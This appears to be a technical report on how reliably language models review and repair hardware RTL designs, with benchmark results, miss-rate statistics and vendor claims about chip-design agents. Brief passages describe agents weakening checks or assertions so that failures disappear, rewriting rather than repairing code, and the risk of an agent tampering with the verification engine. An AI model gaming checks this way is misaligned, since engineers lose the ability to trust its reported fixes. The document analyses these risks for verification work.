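Bhadra measured how reliable such evidence is for RTLLM, a widely used public benchmark. He planted small faults in 46 of its reference designs and ran the benchmark's own tests on them. For 72% of the designs, the tests caught fewer than 95% of the faults, and for three designs they caught none. In two of those three, the undetected faults included an inverted main output. Bhadra works alone and has twice corrected the score of his own test suite, which fell from 60 of 60 testbenches above the 95% mark to 46. The 72% may therefore change too, but the undetected inverted outputs are hard to dismiss. If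 tests this weak were used to build an answer key, it could list a faulty module as correct, and a model that rightly rejected the module would be scored as making a false rejection.

Simulation can also reject correct repairs. In *What Do RTL Repair Benchmarks Actually Measure?*, Zhu and Ranawat (2026) tested whether GPT-5.5 repairs faulty RTL better when it has the specification. They used 79 faulty designs and compared each repair with the correct design over 200 simulated clock cycles. Having the specification lowered the success rate by 11.4 percentage points. When they ignored only the first cycle, it raised the rate by 7.6 points, and when they scored the repairs by formal proof, it raised the rate by 8.9 points. Many registers have no defined value until the circuit resets, so two designs that behave identically in use can differ before reset. The answer key therefore has to state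 whether behaviour before reset counts.

Zhu and Ranawat also point out that agreement over 200 cycles does not prove two designs equivalent. The watchdog with the wrong operator would match the correct one as long as the count climbed from below the threshold. For correct cases, a formal proof of equivalence to a trusted design is a better oracle when the prover can finish. Someone still has to check the trusted design against the specification.

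After the run, an engineer examines every miss. Mahmud found that in six of his original 120 pairs, the supposedly faulty module did the same job as the correct one. It failed its test only because of quirks in the simulation, such as a written-in delay that would not exist in the hardware. Those six pairs accounted for 59 of the 118 misses by the twelve models he tested. Before he removed them, most of the models appeared to be especially bad at detecting faults from one particular source.

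A supplier that wants its tool to pass can abuse this step, because it has a reason to excuse the misses and none to re-examine the successes. It can reduce this bias by applying any new exclusion rule to every case and by giving the audit to someone who hasn't seen the model's verdicts. Rejections of supposedly correct modules should be checked just as carefully. All twelve of Mahmud's models were marked wrong on one module because the specification didn't match the reference design.

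### Where the faulty cases come from

Bugs from a company's past projects are the most realistic test cases, but they are scarce. In *VeriBugBench*, Meng, Feng and colleagues (2026) worked from 1,298 records of bug fixes in 300 open-source Verilog projects, about four per project, and they note that collections of real bugs take a lot of work to expand. For each bug, an engineer has to recover the faulty version, the specification as it stood at the time and a test that shows the failure. A collection of past bugs also contains only those that somebody found, while a reviewer model would be most valuable for catching the ones that people missed.

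Engineers can instead plant faults by hand and target the behavior that worries them most, such as what happens when software lowers the watchdog's threshold below the current count. If each fault takes an hour to plant and confirm, 300 faults take one engineer about two months. Planting faults by hand biases the test toward mistakes that engineers can think of, and they probably also look for those mistakes when they review.

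Synthetic mutants take far less work to produce. Meng and colleagues wrote software that reverses common repairs. For example, if engineers often fix a design by adding a missing assignment, the software creates a fault by deleting one. Using 19 such rules, it found 167,750 places to change in 45 projects. From a sample of these, it produced 7,358 candidates and kept the 2,608 that ran and gave visibly different output from the original. Each mutant contains a single edit, so the set has no faults that span several places. Some kinds of edit are also rare, such as those to declarations, which make up 1.4% of the statement-level edits in the mutants and 26% in the real fixes. Models also catch mutants more easily than real bugs.

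Some of the 4,750 discarded candidates would not run and some were harmless, but others may have been real faults that the tests never triggered. For example, if a project's tests always started the watchdog's count below the threshold and waited for the first reset request, they could miss the *equal to* fault, which would then be discarded.

Language models can also write the faults. In *BugGen 2.0* (Luu, Quinn and colleagues, 2026), conventional software picks a line and a compatible type of fault from a list of sixteen, such as a swapped signal or a corrupted handshake, and the model rewrites only that spot. The software then compiles and simulates the result, and accepts it if at least two of the design's existing tests fail. A faulty design can contain up to three such edits. On four OpenTitan circuits and a processor core, each accepted design took only about 3,700 to 8,300 tokens.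 Simulating a fault takes longer than writing one, so BugGen 2.0 can also write further faults at lines where an earlier one succeeded, simulate only some of these variants, and estimate how many of the rest would make a test fail.

Skipping most of the simulation would be a mistake for a known-answer test. When Luu and colleagues simulated all 386 variants in one run on OpenTitan's encryption circuit, 86 didn't meet even the looser condition for variants, which is to compile and fail one test. An estimate of the total may be good enough for training a debugging tool, but an answer key needs a verdict on each case. The full simulation took 27.3 hours, against 12.3 for a separate run that skipped most of it, and a supplier should be willing to spend the extra time.

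The acceptance rule also selects faults that the existing tests already catch, where a company least needs a reviewer. *BugGen* (Jasper and Luu, 2025), which describes the predecessor of this system, reported 104 bugs that OpenTitan's regression tests had not detected. To use such faults as test cases, a company would need a different oracle, such as a formal prover or an engineer. Luu and colleagues say they have not studied how their faults spread through a module or affect the behaviour of the whole design, so nobody knows how many would matter in a vehicle.

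Models also introduce faults by accident when they write code, and 97 of Mahmud's 114 faulty modules were produced this way. Such faults are the natural test cases if the reviewer will check generated code, but they may not represent the mistakes of human designers well.

A safety argument needs test cases from more than one source. A sensible set would use the company's own bugs for the cases they cover, add planted faults for the known dangers, and fill the remaining gaps with mutants and model-generated faults. The supplier should report results for each source separately, because in a combined score many easy mutants can hide misses among a few real bugs.

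### Why the test needs correct cases

Consider a tool that rejects every module. It never misses a fault, and it is useless. A test made up only of faulty modules would give it a perfect score, so the supplier has to measure two rates:

$$\text{false acceptance rate} = \frac{\text{faulty cases accepted}}{\text{all faulty cases}}$$

$$\text{false rejection rate} = \frac{\text{correct cases rejected}}{\text{all correct cases}}$$

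A tool that rejects every module misses 0% of the faulty ones and rejects 100% of the correct ones. Real models can show a similar tendency. With Mahmud's standard prompt, GPT-4.1 mini missed only 3 of the 114 faulty modules but rejected 61 of the 114 correct ones.

Each rate needs its own denominator. Fang and colleagues planted defects in 90 designs and reported a "false-positive rate" for the sound lines a tool flagged in them. This rate measures how many false alarms accompany a real defect. It doesn't measure how often the tool would reject a design with no defects, so a supplier can't use it as a false rejection rate.

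A test with equal numbers of faulty and correct modules also understates how troublesome false rejections will be in practice, where most modules are correct. If 20 of 1,000 modules are faulty, a model that catches all 20 but rejects 10% of the correct ones raises 118 objections, of which 98 are wrong. Engineers who find that five out of six objections are mistaken may stop reading them carefully and miss some of the real faults.

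### What zero misses proves

Suppose a model misses none of the faulty cases. Its true miss rate could still be above zero, because it may have been lucky. If the true rate is *p* and the cases are independent, the probability of catching all *n* of them is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The usual convention is to rule out any *p* for which this probability is below 5%. Setting it equal to 0.05 and solving for *p* gives the one-sided 95% upper bound:

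$$p_{\text{max}} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

| Faulty cases, none missed | Upper bound on the miss rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 114 | 2.6% |
| 299 | just under 1% |
| 2,995 | just under 0.1% |

For all but the smallest tests, 3/*n* is a good approximation. One of Mahmud's models, Gemini 3.8 Flash, missed none of the 114 faulty modules, and the table shows that this is compatible with missing one fault in forty. (Mahmud gives 3.2% for zero misses in 114, because he uses a two-sided interval, which puts only 2.5% in each tail.)

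A supplier that wants to claim a miss rate below 1% therefore needs 299 faulty cases and no misses. A single miss raises the bound to about 1.6%, and the supplier would have needed 473 cases to make the same claim. Even a model whose true miss rate is well below 1%, at 1 fault in 500, would fail the 299-case test about 45% of the time.

Adjusting the prompt after a failure and trying again makes it more likely that a poor model will pass. A model with a true miss rate of 1% has about a 5% chance of passing the test by luck. If a supplier tries ten prompts that are all this poor, each on a fresh set of cases, the chance that at least one passes is about 40%. The supplier should tune prompts on a separate set of cases and record how many times it runs the final test.

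A bound of 0.1% requires 2,995 cases, which is impractical. Even VeriBugBench, which was built automatically from 45 projects, has fewer faults than that. A company is unlikely to find that many distinct bugs in its own archives, so a known-answer test alone can hardly support a claim that a reviewer misses fewer than one fault in a thousand.

### Three hundred variants of one bug

The formula assumes that the cases are independent and represent the faults the model will encounter. Both assumptions are easy to break without noticing.

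Suppose that, to save time, a company makes 300 variants of the watchdog's *equal to* fault by renaming signals, changing the threshold and copying the counter into other modules. The model catches all 300, and the formula gives a bound just under 1%. But a model that recognises this mistake once will very probably recognise it every time, so the 300 results provide little more information than one. The effective value of *n* is close to 1, where the bound is 95%. The test shows that the model can spot one kind of wrong comparison, but not whether it can spot a missing synchroniser between two clocks.

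Real test sets have milder forms of the same problem. Zhu and Ranawat's second experiment used 274 faulty designs that came from only 112 tasks, and they declined to calculate statistical significance as if each design were independent. BugGen 2.0's variants share lines of code with the faults they came from. VeriBugBench's 2,608 faults come from 45 projects, and if a model's success depended entirely on the project, a perfect score would support a bound of only about 6%. Mahmud kept one pair per design for this reason, which cut one of his sources from 251 usable pairs to 103. A supplier can keep its variants, but it should use the number of distinct bugs as *n*.

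Even 299 distinct bugs support a claim only about faults like them. If ten of them are clock domain crossing bugs, zero misses among those ten gives an upper bound of 26% on the miss rate for crossings. To claim a bound of 1% for each of five kinds of fault, the supplier needs 299 of each, or 1,495 in total. A perfect score on Mahmud's modules, which have between 6 and 134 lines, would also be weak evidence about a module with 3,000 lines.

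### What to rerun when something changes

The result applies to the configuration that the supplier froze.

| Change or discovery | What to rerun |
|---|---|
| The provider updates or replaces the model | The whole test, on faulty and correct cases, with fresh cases where possible |
| Someone edits the prompt, a setting, a tool or the documents the model can search | The whole test |
| The company adopts a new design style | New faulty and correct cases in that style |
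| The model gives different verdicts on the same case | Every case, several times |
| The answers may be in the model's training data | The test with new, private cases in place of the suspect ones |

A small edit to a prompt can greatly change a model's error rates. Mahmud's standard prompt asked for the verdict first and then the reason. He also tested a version that reversed the order and told the model to trace the circuit's behaviour before deciding. With this version, GPT-4.1 mini's overall accuracy rose from 72% to 84%, and the number of correct modules it rejected fell from 61 to 21. But the number of faulty modules it missed rose from 3 to 16, or from 2.6% to 14.0% of all faulty modules. A team that compared the prompts on accuracy alone would have chosen the one that missed more faults.

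Provider updates are harder to control, because a company that rents a model may know it only by a name that the provider can reuse for a new version. Zhu and Ranawat had not kept the exact versions behind their results, so they describe the results as snapshots of past behaviour. Where the provider offers a fixed version, the supplier should use it. The supplier can also download an open-weight model, keep the files and run it on its own machines. If neither is possible, it can repeat a small set of cases every day to detect changes, but a small set catches only large changes. A clean result on 30 cases still allows a miss rate of 9.5%.

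The same model can also give different verdicts on the same module. Mahmud asked three models for five verdicts on each module, with a setting that lets the answers vary, and between 6% and 7% of the modules got mixed verdicts. If engineers will run the reviewer once per module, one fair measure is the average miss rate over several runs. A stricter test counts a miss if any run accepts the fault. With either measure, the sample size in the formula is still 299 when each of 299 cases is run five times.

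Test results can be misleading if the model was trained on the test cases. A model trained on the correct version of a module may detect a planted fault by comparison with the memorised version, which it could not do for a new design. *VeriContaminated* (Wang, Shao and colleagues, 2025) looked for signs of this in two public benchmarks, VerilogEval and RTLLM. One method checks whether a model's repeated answers are unusually similar, and the other checks whether the model assigns high probability to even the least predictable parts of a text. For GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, both methods flagged at least 97% of the problems. For other models, they disagreed widely. On RTLLM, one flagged 24% of the problems for LLaMA 2 and the other 84%, so neither figure can be taken as a measurement of what the model memorised. These models are old, but the same files had been public for longer when newer models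 were trained, and most of Mahmud's correct modules come from VerilogEval.

As a remedy, the survey *LLMs for Secure Hardware Design and Related Problems* (2026) proposes using private test sets and continually renewing them. A supplier has plenty of private RTL, but it should check whether the model provider may train on customer submissions. If it may, the first run could leak the test. The supplier's engineers can also spoil a test case by editing the prompt to catch a fault the model missed, because that case then no longer shows how the model handles unfamiliar faults.

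A record of past use does not carry over to a changed model. When a compiler vendor fixes one optimisation, it can list the files it changed and argue that the rest of the compiler behaves as before. The provider of a retrained language model has no such list, because the model may now answer any question differently. The new model may be better on average and still miss a fault that the old one always caught. Even for the old model, past use was weak evidence of a low miss rate, because nobody knew how many faults it had been shown.

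Rerunning the test takes fairly little work once the cases exist. With 299 faulty and 299 correct modules and five runs of each, the supplier needs 2,990 replies, about a sixth as many as Mahmud collected for his study. Most of the work is examining the errors and replacing the cases that are no longer secret.

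## How reliable models are at reviewing and repairing hardware designs

Mahmud's RTLReviewBench, a set of 114 pairs of modules, is close to the known-answer test that a supplier would need. Twelve models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Meta each judged all 228 modules one at a time, without a simulator or any other tool. They could call each module correct or faulty, or decline to judge.

### Misses and false rejections

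Eleven of the twelve models missed at most four of the faulty modules (3.5%), while Llama 3.3 70B missed 30. The number of correct modules that each model wrongly rejected varied more, from 2 of 114 to 67 (59%). In total, the twelve models made 325 false rejections and 59 misses.

| Model | Faulty modules missed (of 114) | Correct modules rejected (of 114) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 4 (3.5%) | 2 (1.8%) |
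| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 (0.9%) | 6 (5.3%) |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0 | 15 (13.2%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3 (2.6%) | 13 (11.4%) |
| gpt-oss-120b | 2 (1.8%) | 17 (14.9%) |
| GPT-5.4 | 4 (3.5%) | 33 (28.9%) |
| GPT-4.1 | 2 (1.8%) | 67 (58.8%) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 30 (26.3%) | 47 (41.2%) |

Claude Haiku 5.5, which Mahmud classes as a budget model, did better than the flagships GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. This doesn't show that small models are better reviewers, because Haiku 5.5 is a newer generation than Sonnet 4.6 and typically produced nearly 500 tokens per answer, compared with about 70 for GPT-5.4. Letting Haiku reason at length before answering did not change its accuracy.

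Twelve of the 325 false rejections are not really model errors, because they concern the module whose reference design contradicts its specification. Every model rejected that module. Excluding it, Claude Haiku 5.5 wrongly rejected only one module.

### A correct multiplier that a model rejected

One of the correct modules multiplies two 4-bit numbers, much as people do on paper. For each bit of the second number that is 1, it shifts a copy of the first number left by that bit's position. Then it adds up the copies. To multiply 13 by 8, for example, it shifts 1101 (13 in binary) left three places to get 1101000, which is 104.

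Gemini 3.8 Flash rejected this module with a stated confidence of 0.98. Its stated reason was that a 4-bit number stays 4 bits wide when shifted, so the upper bits are lost. If that were true, 13 times 8 would come out as 8 (1000 in binary).

The objection misapplies a real Verilog rule. When the result of a shift is assigned directly to a wider signal, Verilog widens the number to fit the destination before shifting it. The destination here has 8 bits, so nothing is lost. If the designer had put the same shift inside a concatenation, which joins groups of bits end to end, the number would have stayed 4 bits wide and the objection would have been right. An engineer who can't remember the rule can check by simulating 13 times 8.

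Mahmud sorted the 86 false rejections that five commercial models made into four groups. In 38, the model made mistakes about signal widths, state encoding and similar technicalities. Another 30 concerned timing, reset style or some convention, and often relied on a requirement that wasn't in the specification. (For the watchdog, an example would be rejecting a design because the reset request comes one tick too early when the specification doesn't mention a delay.) In 15, the model mostly rejected legal constructs as improper, and 3 were self-contradictory. GPT-4.1 mini made 61 of the 86, so the totals mostly reflect that model, but Gemini 3.8 Flash's 15 were spread fairly evenly over the three largest groups.

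The misses sometimes involve the same technicalities. In one faulty module, the designer gave a state the number 20 but allowed only 4 bits for it, so the hardware stores 4, which is already the number of another state. GPT-5.4 and GPT-4.1 mini both accepted this module, although here the truncation was real. In another, a register should hold the last nine input bits, but eight of its bits reload their own values on every tick and never change. Claude Haiku 5.5 accepted this module after wrongly explaining that the register holds the last nine inputs, as the specification required.

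### A thousand modules, twenty of them faulty

Suppose again that 20 of 1,000 modules are faulty, and that the models make errors at the rates Mahmud measured:

| Model | Faults missed (of 20) | False alarms (from 980 correct modules) | Share of objections that are real faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.7 | 17 | 53% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.2 | 52 | 28% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0 | 129 | 13% |
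| GPT-5.4 | 0.7 | 284 | 6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.4 | 576 | 3% |

Gemini 3.8 Flash would find all 20 faults and raise about 129 false alarms. One engineer would need about a week to dismiss them, assuming twenty minutes each. That might be worthwhile for a brake controller, provided the engineer is still reading carefully after a hundred alarms. With GPT-4.1, the engineer would need about five weeks and might as well review every module without the model.

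These estimates are rough. Gemini 3.8 Flash's 15 rejections in 114 modules give a 95% range of 7.6% to 20.8% for its false rejection rate, or about 75 to 200 false alarms. The estimates also depend on the share of modules assumed to be faulty. In early drafts, where perhaps 200 modules in 1,000 are faulty, the same model would raise about 105 false alarms along with 200 real ones, and few people would object to that many.

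The test is too small to show which model tends to miss fewer faults. Gemini 3.8 Flash missed none and Claude Haiku 5.5 missed four, but if the two were equally good at finding faults, and four faults were each missed by exactly one of them, there would still be a one in eight chance that the same model missed all four. The difference in false alarms, 2 against 15, is much too large to be luck.

### How much a score of zero misses is worth

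If Gemini 3.8 Flash's true miss rate were at the upper bound of 2.6%, it would miss about one fault per two thousand modules in the example.

The zero itself is also open to doubt. A model can reject a faulty module for a bad reason and still get full credit, so Mahmud had the explanations checked for all 1,309 faulty modules that the models correctly rejected. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged the explanations, and Gemini 3.1 Pro broke ties. They found that 94% of the explanations named the real defect and that 50 described a defect that didn't exist. A person reviewed those 50 and agreed with the judges on 48. Both judges rated explanations from their own company's models more favorably, so the 94% may be slightly too high.

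In one of these cases, the specification wanted the circuit to change state only on a rising clock edge, but the faulty module also reset itself immediately whenever its reset signal rose. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 both rejected the module, blamed a legal way of driving an output, and said nothing about the reset. An engineer who knew that the construct was legal would have dismissed the objection and kept the fault. (Gemini 3.1 Pro correctly accepted the construct and then overlooked the reset, which was its only miss.)

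Two of Gemini 3.8 Flash's 114 detections had false explanations. Counting these as misses, as in a strict known-answer test, raises the upper bound on its miss rate from 2.6% to 5.4%. Llama 3.3 70B rejected 74% of the faulty modules and gave the right reason for only 41%.

The choice of faults also affects the results. For 42 designs, Mahmud had both a real bug, meaning one that a language model had produced while trying to write correct code, and a synthetic mutant. The twelve models gave 504 verdicts on each kind of fault, and missed 28 of the real bugs and 9 of the mutants. The verdicts are far from independent, since they concern only 42 designs, and the difference was not statistically significant for any single model. But ten of the twelve models missed more real bugs than mutants, and the gap remains without the weakest model, Llama 3.3 70B, when the totals are 19 and 5.

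Mahmud's explanation is that a mutant usually differs from good code in one visible symbol, while a bug written by a model is part of code that looks right as a whole. This seems plausible, but nobody has tested it. A company that tests its reviewer only on mutants would probably underestimate how many real bugs the reviewer will miss. Mutants can still be informative, since Gemini 3.8 Flash missed one of the 50 mutants in the full set but none of the 114 real faults.

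Errors in the answer key can distort the miss rate even more. Leaving in the six flawed pairs described earlier would have raised Claude Haiku 5.5's miss rate from 3.5% to 8.3%.

### Changing the prompt and asking again

Under Mahmud's standard prompt, models gave their verdict before their reason. Because a language model writes its answer from beginning to end, the reason could not influence the verdict. In 15 answers, the model gave a verdict, then worked through the circuit and reached the opposite conclusion. GPT-4.1 mini, for instance, called a correct module faulty and then wrote "The code is correct." Software that reads only the verdict would record this as a false rejection.

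Mahmud's alternative prompt changed both the order and the instructions, so he tested each change alone on the three models that had gained most. Putting the reason before the verdict raised accuracy by 8 percentage points on average. Adding the instruction to trace, with the verdict still first, lowered it by 1 point. Both changes together raised it by 13 points.

Whether that makes a safer reviewer depends on the model, so a supplier can't assume that a prompt which helps one model will help another. GPT-4.1's false rejections fell from 67 to 22, but its misses rose from 2 to 10. In the thousand-module example, it would raise 189 false alarms instead of 576, but miss nearly two faults in 20 instead of fewer than one in 20. Gemma 4 31B's false rejections fell from 44 to 18, and its misses stayed at 4. The strongest models changed little because they already reasoned before answering or wrote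 longer answers.

Asking a model the same question several times and taking the majority answer didn't improve accuracy. Mahmud tried this with five verdicts per module from each of three models, and accuracy stayed the same or fell by up to 1.3 points. GPT-5.4 was wrong all five times on 28 of the 228 modules, so voting among its own answers can't correct those errors. Combining different models may help, depending on whether they make different mistakes.

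Filtering objections by the model's stated confidence does not work for models that answer briefly. Gemma 4 31B reported full confidence on 224 of the 228 modules and got 48 wrong. Models that reason at length gave better estimates on average, but an engineer who trusted every objection rated 0.98 would have rewritten the multiplier needlessly.

### From thirty-line modules to a real chip

The modules in RTLReviewBench average 29 lines. Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *ChipBench*, put industrial Verilog modules at more than 10,000 lines, which sounds high for a single module but is about right for a large block made of many. Even within RTLReviewBench, the longer modules drew the most false rejections. These modules came from ChipBench, which supplied 17 of the 114 pairs.

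ChipBench also shows how far scores can fall on harder tasks, although for writing code rather than reviewing it. Its modules average 62 lines, against 16 in VerilogEval, the older public benchmark from which most of Mahmud's modules come. MAGE, a system of several cooperating agents, had solved over 95% of the older tasks but solved 37% of ChipBench's. The 37% is a rough figure, because it is an average that gives nine processor modules as much weight as the thirty or so simplest ones. But no model could write more than two of the nine processor modules correctly, even in ten attempts. The models were the best of late 2025 and some older ones, and newer models would presumably do better.

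*MARVEL* (Collini, Ahmad and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to a review of full-size blocks. The researchers used a version of the OpenTitan chip in which the organisers of a security competition had planted vulnerabilities. Their system, built on GPT-5, could read the documentation and run a lint tool, a formal prover and a simulator. It reported 51 problems in twelve blocks of about 2,600 to 15,000 lines. Two of the researchers judged that 19 were real vulnerabilities, 14 were reasonable warnings and 18 were false. The blocks contained 39 planted bugs, so the system missed 20, or 51%. It found 1 of the 10 in the controller for one-time programmable memory. It also made nine false reports on the three blocks that had no planted bugs.

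The 51% miss rate can't be compared directly with Mahmud's 3.5%. Collini and colleagues used an older model, ran the system once per block, and gave it the much harder task of finding an unknown number of vulnerabilities in thousands of lines, rather than judging one small module against its specification. Still, it would be unwise to assume that a model that misses 3% of the faults in small modules will miss a similar share in a whole block. A company could review each of the block's modules separately, but the model would then miss faults in how the modules interact, and many small modules inside a chip have no specification of their own.

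Several other features of RTLReviewBench limit what a supplier can conclude from it:

- The 97 faulty modules written by language models all came from a single family, Qwen2.5-Coder, and newer models may make different mistakes.
- The models scored better on the VerilogEval designs, which they may have seen in training, than on the newer ChipBench modules, although the difference in length could also explain that.
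- Simulation established which modules were correct, without a formal proof of equivalence.
- It is a preprint by one author. Mahmud has released every response, so others can check the counts.

The twelve models tested also don't include some of the newest, such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, which may well make fewer errors. The finding most likely to apply to newer models is that a reviewer with few misses can still have a high false rejection rate, since that was true of most of the twelve.

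None of these tests used a chip designed for a safety function such as braking. Such chips contain parts whose faults matter only when something else has already failed. For example, a faulty watchdog timer may seem to work until the processor stalls. The rate at which models miss such faults is unknown, so a supplier would have to include them in its own test.

### Repairing faults in whole projects

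Repairing a design is harder than reviewing it in most respects, but easier in one, because somebody has already established that there is a fault. *HWE-Bench* (Cui, Hou and colleagues, 2026) collects 417 real bugs that developers had fixed in six open-source hardware projects. The model receives a description of the problem and the whole project as it was before the fix. Working as an agent, it has up to six hours to search and edit the files and run tools. The repair counts as successful if a test that the agent hasn't seen fails before the repair and passes after it.

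In Cui and colleagues' test of seven models, GPT-5.4 repaired the most bugs, 295 of 417 (70.7%). Claude Opus 4.6 repaired 68.1%, and Kimi K2.5, the weakest, repaired 47.7%. Forty-five bugs were not repaired by any model. A model's results depend heavily on the set-up. Cui and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 at its highest reasoning setting, and it called tools about 78 times per task. As a reviewer in Mahmud's test, it answered briefly, had no tools and rejected 29% of the correct modules.

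*Evidence-Guided Repository-Level RTL Repair* (Du, Niu and colleagues, 2026) reports more recent results with newer open models, excluding 29 OpenTitan tasks that the researchers couldn't run. DeepSeek V4 Flash solved 70% of the remaining 388 tasks with ordinary agent software and 80% when it had to follow a stricter procedure. In that procedure, the agent reproduces the failure in simulation, records the value of every signal over time, and traces the wrong value back to its source. It then looks for other places in the project that need the same change and replays the original failure to confirm that it is gone.

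| Project | Tasks | Repaired by GPT-5.4 | Repaired by DeepSeek V4 Flash with the stricter procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenTitan (security chip) | 245 | 157 | 169 of 216 |
| XiangShan (large processor) | 54 | 37 | 38 |
| Ibex (small processor) | 35 | 32 | 30 |
| CVA6 (processor) | 35 | 34 | 33 |
| Rocket Chip (processor generator) | 32 | 20 | 26 |
| Caliptra (security block) | 16 | 15 | 16 |

Most of the difference comes from OpenTitan. On the other designs, the newer system repaired 143 of 172 bugs and GPT-5.4 repaired 138. The newer evaluation omitted 29 OpenTitan tasks, but even if all 29 are counted as failures, the newer system would have repaired 69% of the OpenTitan bugs, compared with 64% for GPT-5.4.

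The amount of code in a project explains little of how hard its bugs are to repair. OpenTitan has over thirty times as much code as Rocket Chip, but GPT-5.4 repaired a similar share of the bugs in both. Cui and colleagues attribute differences in difficulty to how many parts of a project a fix involves and to the kinds of bug. Over 40% of Rocket Chip's bugs are errors in configuring or connecting parts, and these tend to show up in a different module from the one that needs fixing.

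Agents repairing hardware designs failed at three stages. Some never found the fault. When the Ibex processor reported illegal instructions incorrectly, agents kept editing the controller, where the symptom appeared, although the error was in the earlier stage that fetches instructions. Others found the right place but misunderstood the hardware. In the XiangShan processor, agents correctly identified the module that checks whether one operation depends on another, then tightened the wrong comparison. The result compiled but broke the ordering that the processor relies on. Others repaired the RTL, the code that describes the hardware, without updating the files connected to it. In OpenTitan, a separate file describes each circuit's registers, and software generates code from it. Several agents corrected the RTL for one register fault and left this description unchanged, so the two no longer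 matched.

Models still misunderstand some hardware bugs when given better evidence. More than half of the tasks that DeepSeek V4 Flash failed with ordinary agent software had a usable recording of the failure. Du and colleagues found that agents given such a recording usually consulted it but could still draw the wrong conclusion. In one OpenTitan task, the recording showed which data fields were wrong but not the order the protocol requires, and the agent left the fields in the old order.

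Some failures are due more to the test than to the agent. For one Ibex task, the hidden test uses three connections whose names appear only in the test and in the developers' fix, so an agent could pass only by guessing the names.

When a repair passes its test, the reported symptom is gone, but a safety engineer also has to know what else changed. About 38% of the files that GPT-5.4 edited were not ones the developers had changed for the same bug. Cui and colleagues examined the extra edits and found them relevant to the fix, but in a safety-related design someone has to review each one.

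### Repairs without a diagnosis

Zhu and Ranawat asked whether a successful repair shows that the model understood the fault. They used 274 faulty modules written by language models, the same collection that supplied most of Mahmud's modules. They gave each model one of three inputs: the faulty code alone, the faulty code with the specification, or the specification alone. A model given only the specification has no code to repair and can only write a new module.

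| Model | Faulty code only | Faulty code and specification | Specification only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 57.3% | 81.5% | 76.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 34.3% | 71.6% | 69.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 29.6% | 51.5% | 56.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 9.5% | 51.6% | 70.0% |

GPT-5.5 succeeded on 81.5% of the modules when it was given the faulty code and on 76.9% when it wasn't, so it could have earned most of its score by writing the modules from scratch. Claude Opus 4.6 did much better without the faulty code than with it. Zhu and Ranawat say this doesn't prove that the models ignored the faulty code, only that the score doesn't distinguish repairs from rewrites. They had only one answer per module in each condition, so differences of a few points mean little.

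How a module is repaired matters even if the result is correct. Suppose a model replaces the faulty watchdog with a new one that bites when the count is *at least* the threshold. The test passes, but nobody learns that the old code had the wrong comparison, so nobody checks whether the same engineer made the same mistake in a second timer. Any review of the old module also doesn't carry over to the new one, including review of points that the test doesn't cover, such as how a new threshold crosses from one clock to the other. A team that wants a repair should therefore ask for the cause and the smallest change that removes it, and check both.

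Rewriting is harder when the agent has no complete specification to start from, as in the HWE-Bench projects or when a formal proof fails in a large design. *FVDebug*, by Bai, Bany Hamad and colleagues, describes a system built at NVIDIA that starts from the prover's counterexample, the sequence of events that breaks an assertion. The system uses the prover to trace why each signal had the value it did, builds a graph of causes, and has a language model generate arguments for and against each suspicious signal before it proposes an explanation and a fix. With o3-mini, an older model, its first fix worked on 71% of 38 test failures, and at least one of its first five worked on 87%. Another language model scored the quality of its explanations, which fell from 0.96 to 0.71 for two failures in the CVA6 processor. Bai and colleagues left the automatic repair of such faults to future work.

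A fix counted as successful if the prover could then prove the original assertion, but a bad fix can also meet that condition. For example, a watchdog that requests a reset on every tick satisfies the assertion that the request is high whenever the count is at least the threshold, but it would make a brake controller unusable by restarting it on every tick. Ruling out this fix would require a second assertion, that the watchdog does not request a reset when the count is below the threshold.

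Sometimes the assertion or the code around it needs repair, rather than the design. On one of NVIDIA's own designs, FVDebug traced a failure to the testbench, which had left one input out of a running count, and an expert's diagnosis confirmed this. The right fix was therefore to change the check. An agent that weakens a check to get rid of a failure makes the same kind of edit, and telling the two edits apart requires someone who knows what the circuit is for.

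## What an independent check of the model's output proves

Companies that sell design agents answer error rates like these with the general argument that the language model only proposes a change, and a deterministic engine decides whether to accept it. On this view, a model that is often wrong wastes time, but its mistakes don't reach the chip.

### What the vendors describe and claim

According to Express Computer, Cadence's ChipStack AI Super Agent interprets the specification, writes RTL, plans the verification, runs simulations in Xcelium and proofs in Jasper, and uses each result to choose its next step until the design passes. Cadence says the agent can be trusted because it is linked to the company's own "signoff-accurate" engines.

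According to Tom's Hardware's *Synopsys debuts Autopilot platform for developing chips autonomously using AI*, a top-level agent in Synopsys AgentEngineer plans the work and assigns specific tasks to smaller agents, which run the engines. When a test fails, one agent reads the logs, groups the errors, forms a hypothesis and inspects the recorded signals to confirm it. The system then rewrites part of the RTL to show that the fix works, and lists its fixes.

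Siemens sells five separate agents in its Questa One toolkit, according to Verdict. They write RTL, handle lint violations, analyse clock domain crossings, plan verification and debug failures. Engineers choose the points at which they review the work.

Cadence and Synopsys both claim "Level 5" autonomy, but each defined its own scale. A Cadence director told Tom's Hardware that the company's demonstration was "bounded Level 5 in one domain" and that most of the technology was at an advanced Level 4. Synopsys says people will still set the limits and give the crucial approvals.

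The speed claims are just as hard to compare:

| Company | Claim | Who measured it, and against what |
|---|---|---|
| Cadence | RTL validation over 40 times faster, with five weeks cut to under a day | An Nvidia deployment; Cadence does not say who measured it |
| Synopsys | Verification up to 50 times faster, with 20% more coverage | Synopsys, against its own workflow without the agents |
| Synopsys | Debugging time 25% to 40% shorter | Synopsys, in early evaluations |
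| Fujitsu | RTL code generation 10% to 30% more productive | Fujitsu, in a Synopsys press release |
| Siemens | Over 10 times faster at measuring the speed and power of basic gates | Siemens |

In September 2026 Tom's Hardware observed that every such figure came from a vendor or a vendor's customer, and that the figures measured different things against different baselines. None of them measures how many faults got past the checks, which is the number a brake supplier would need.

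### What has to be true for the engine to decide

The vendors' argument requires a correct engine, the right question for it to answer, and an agent that can't tamper with either.

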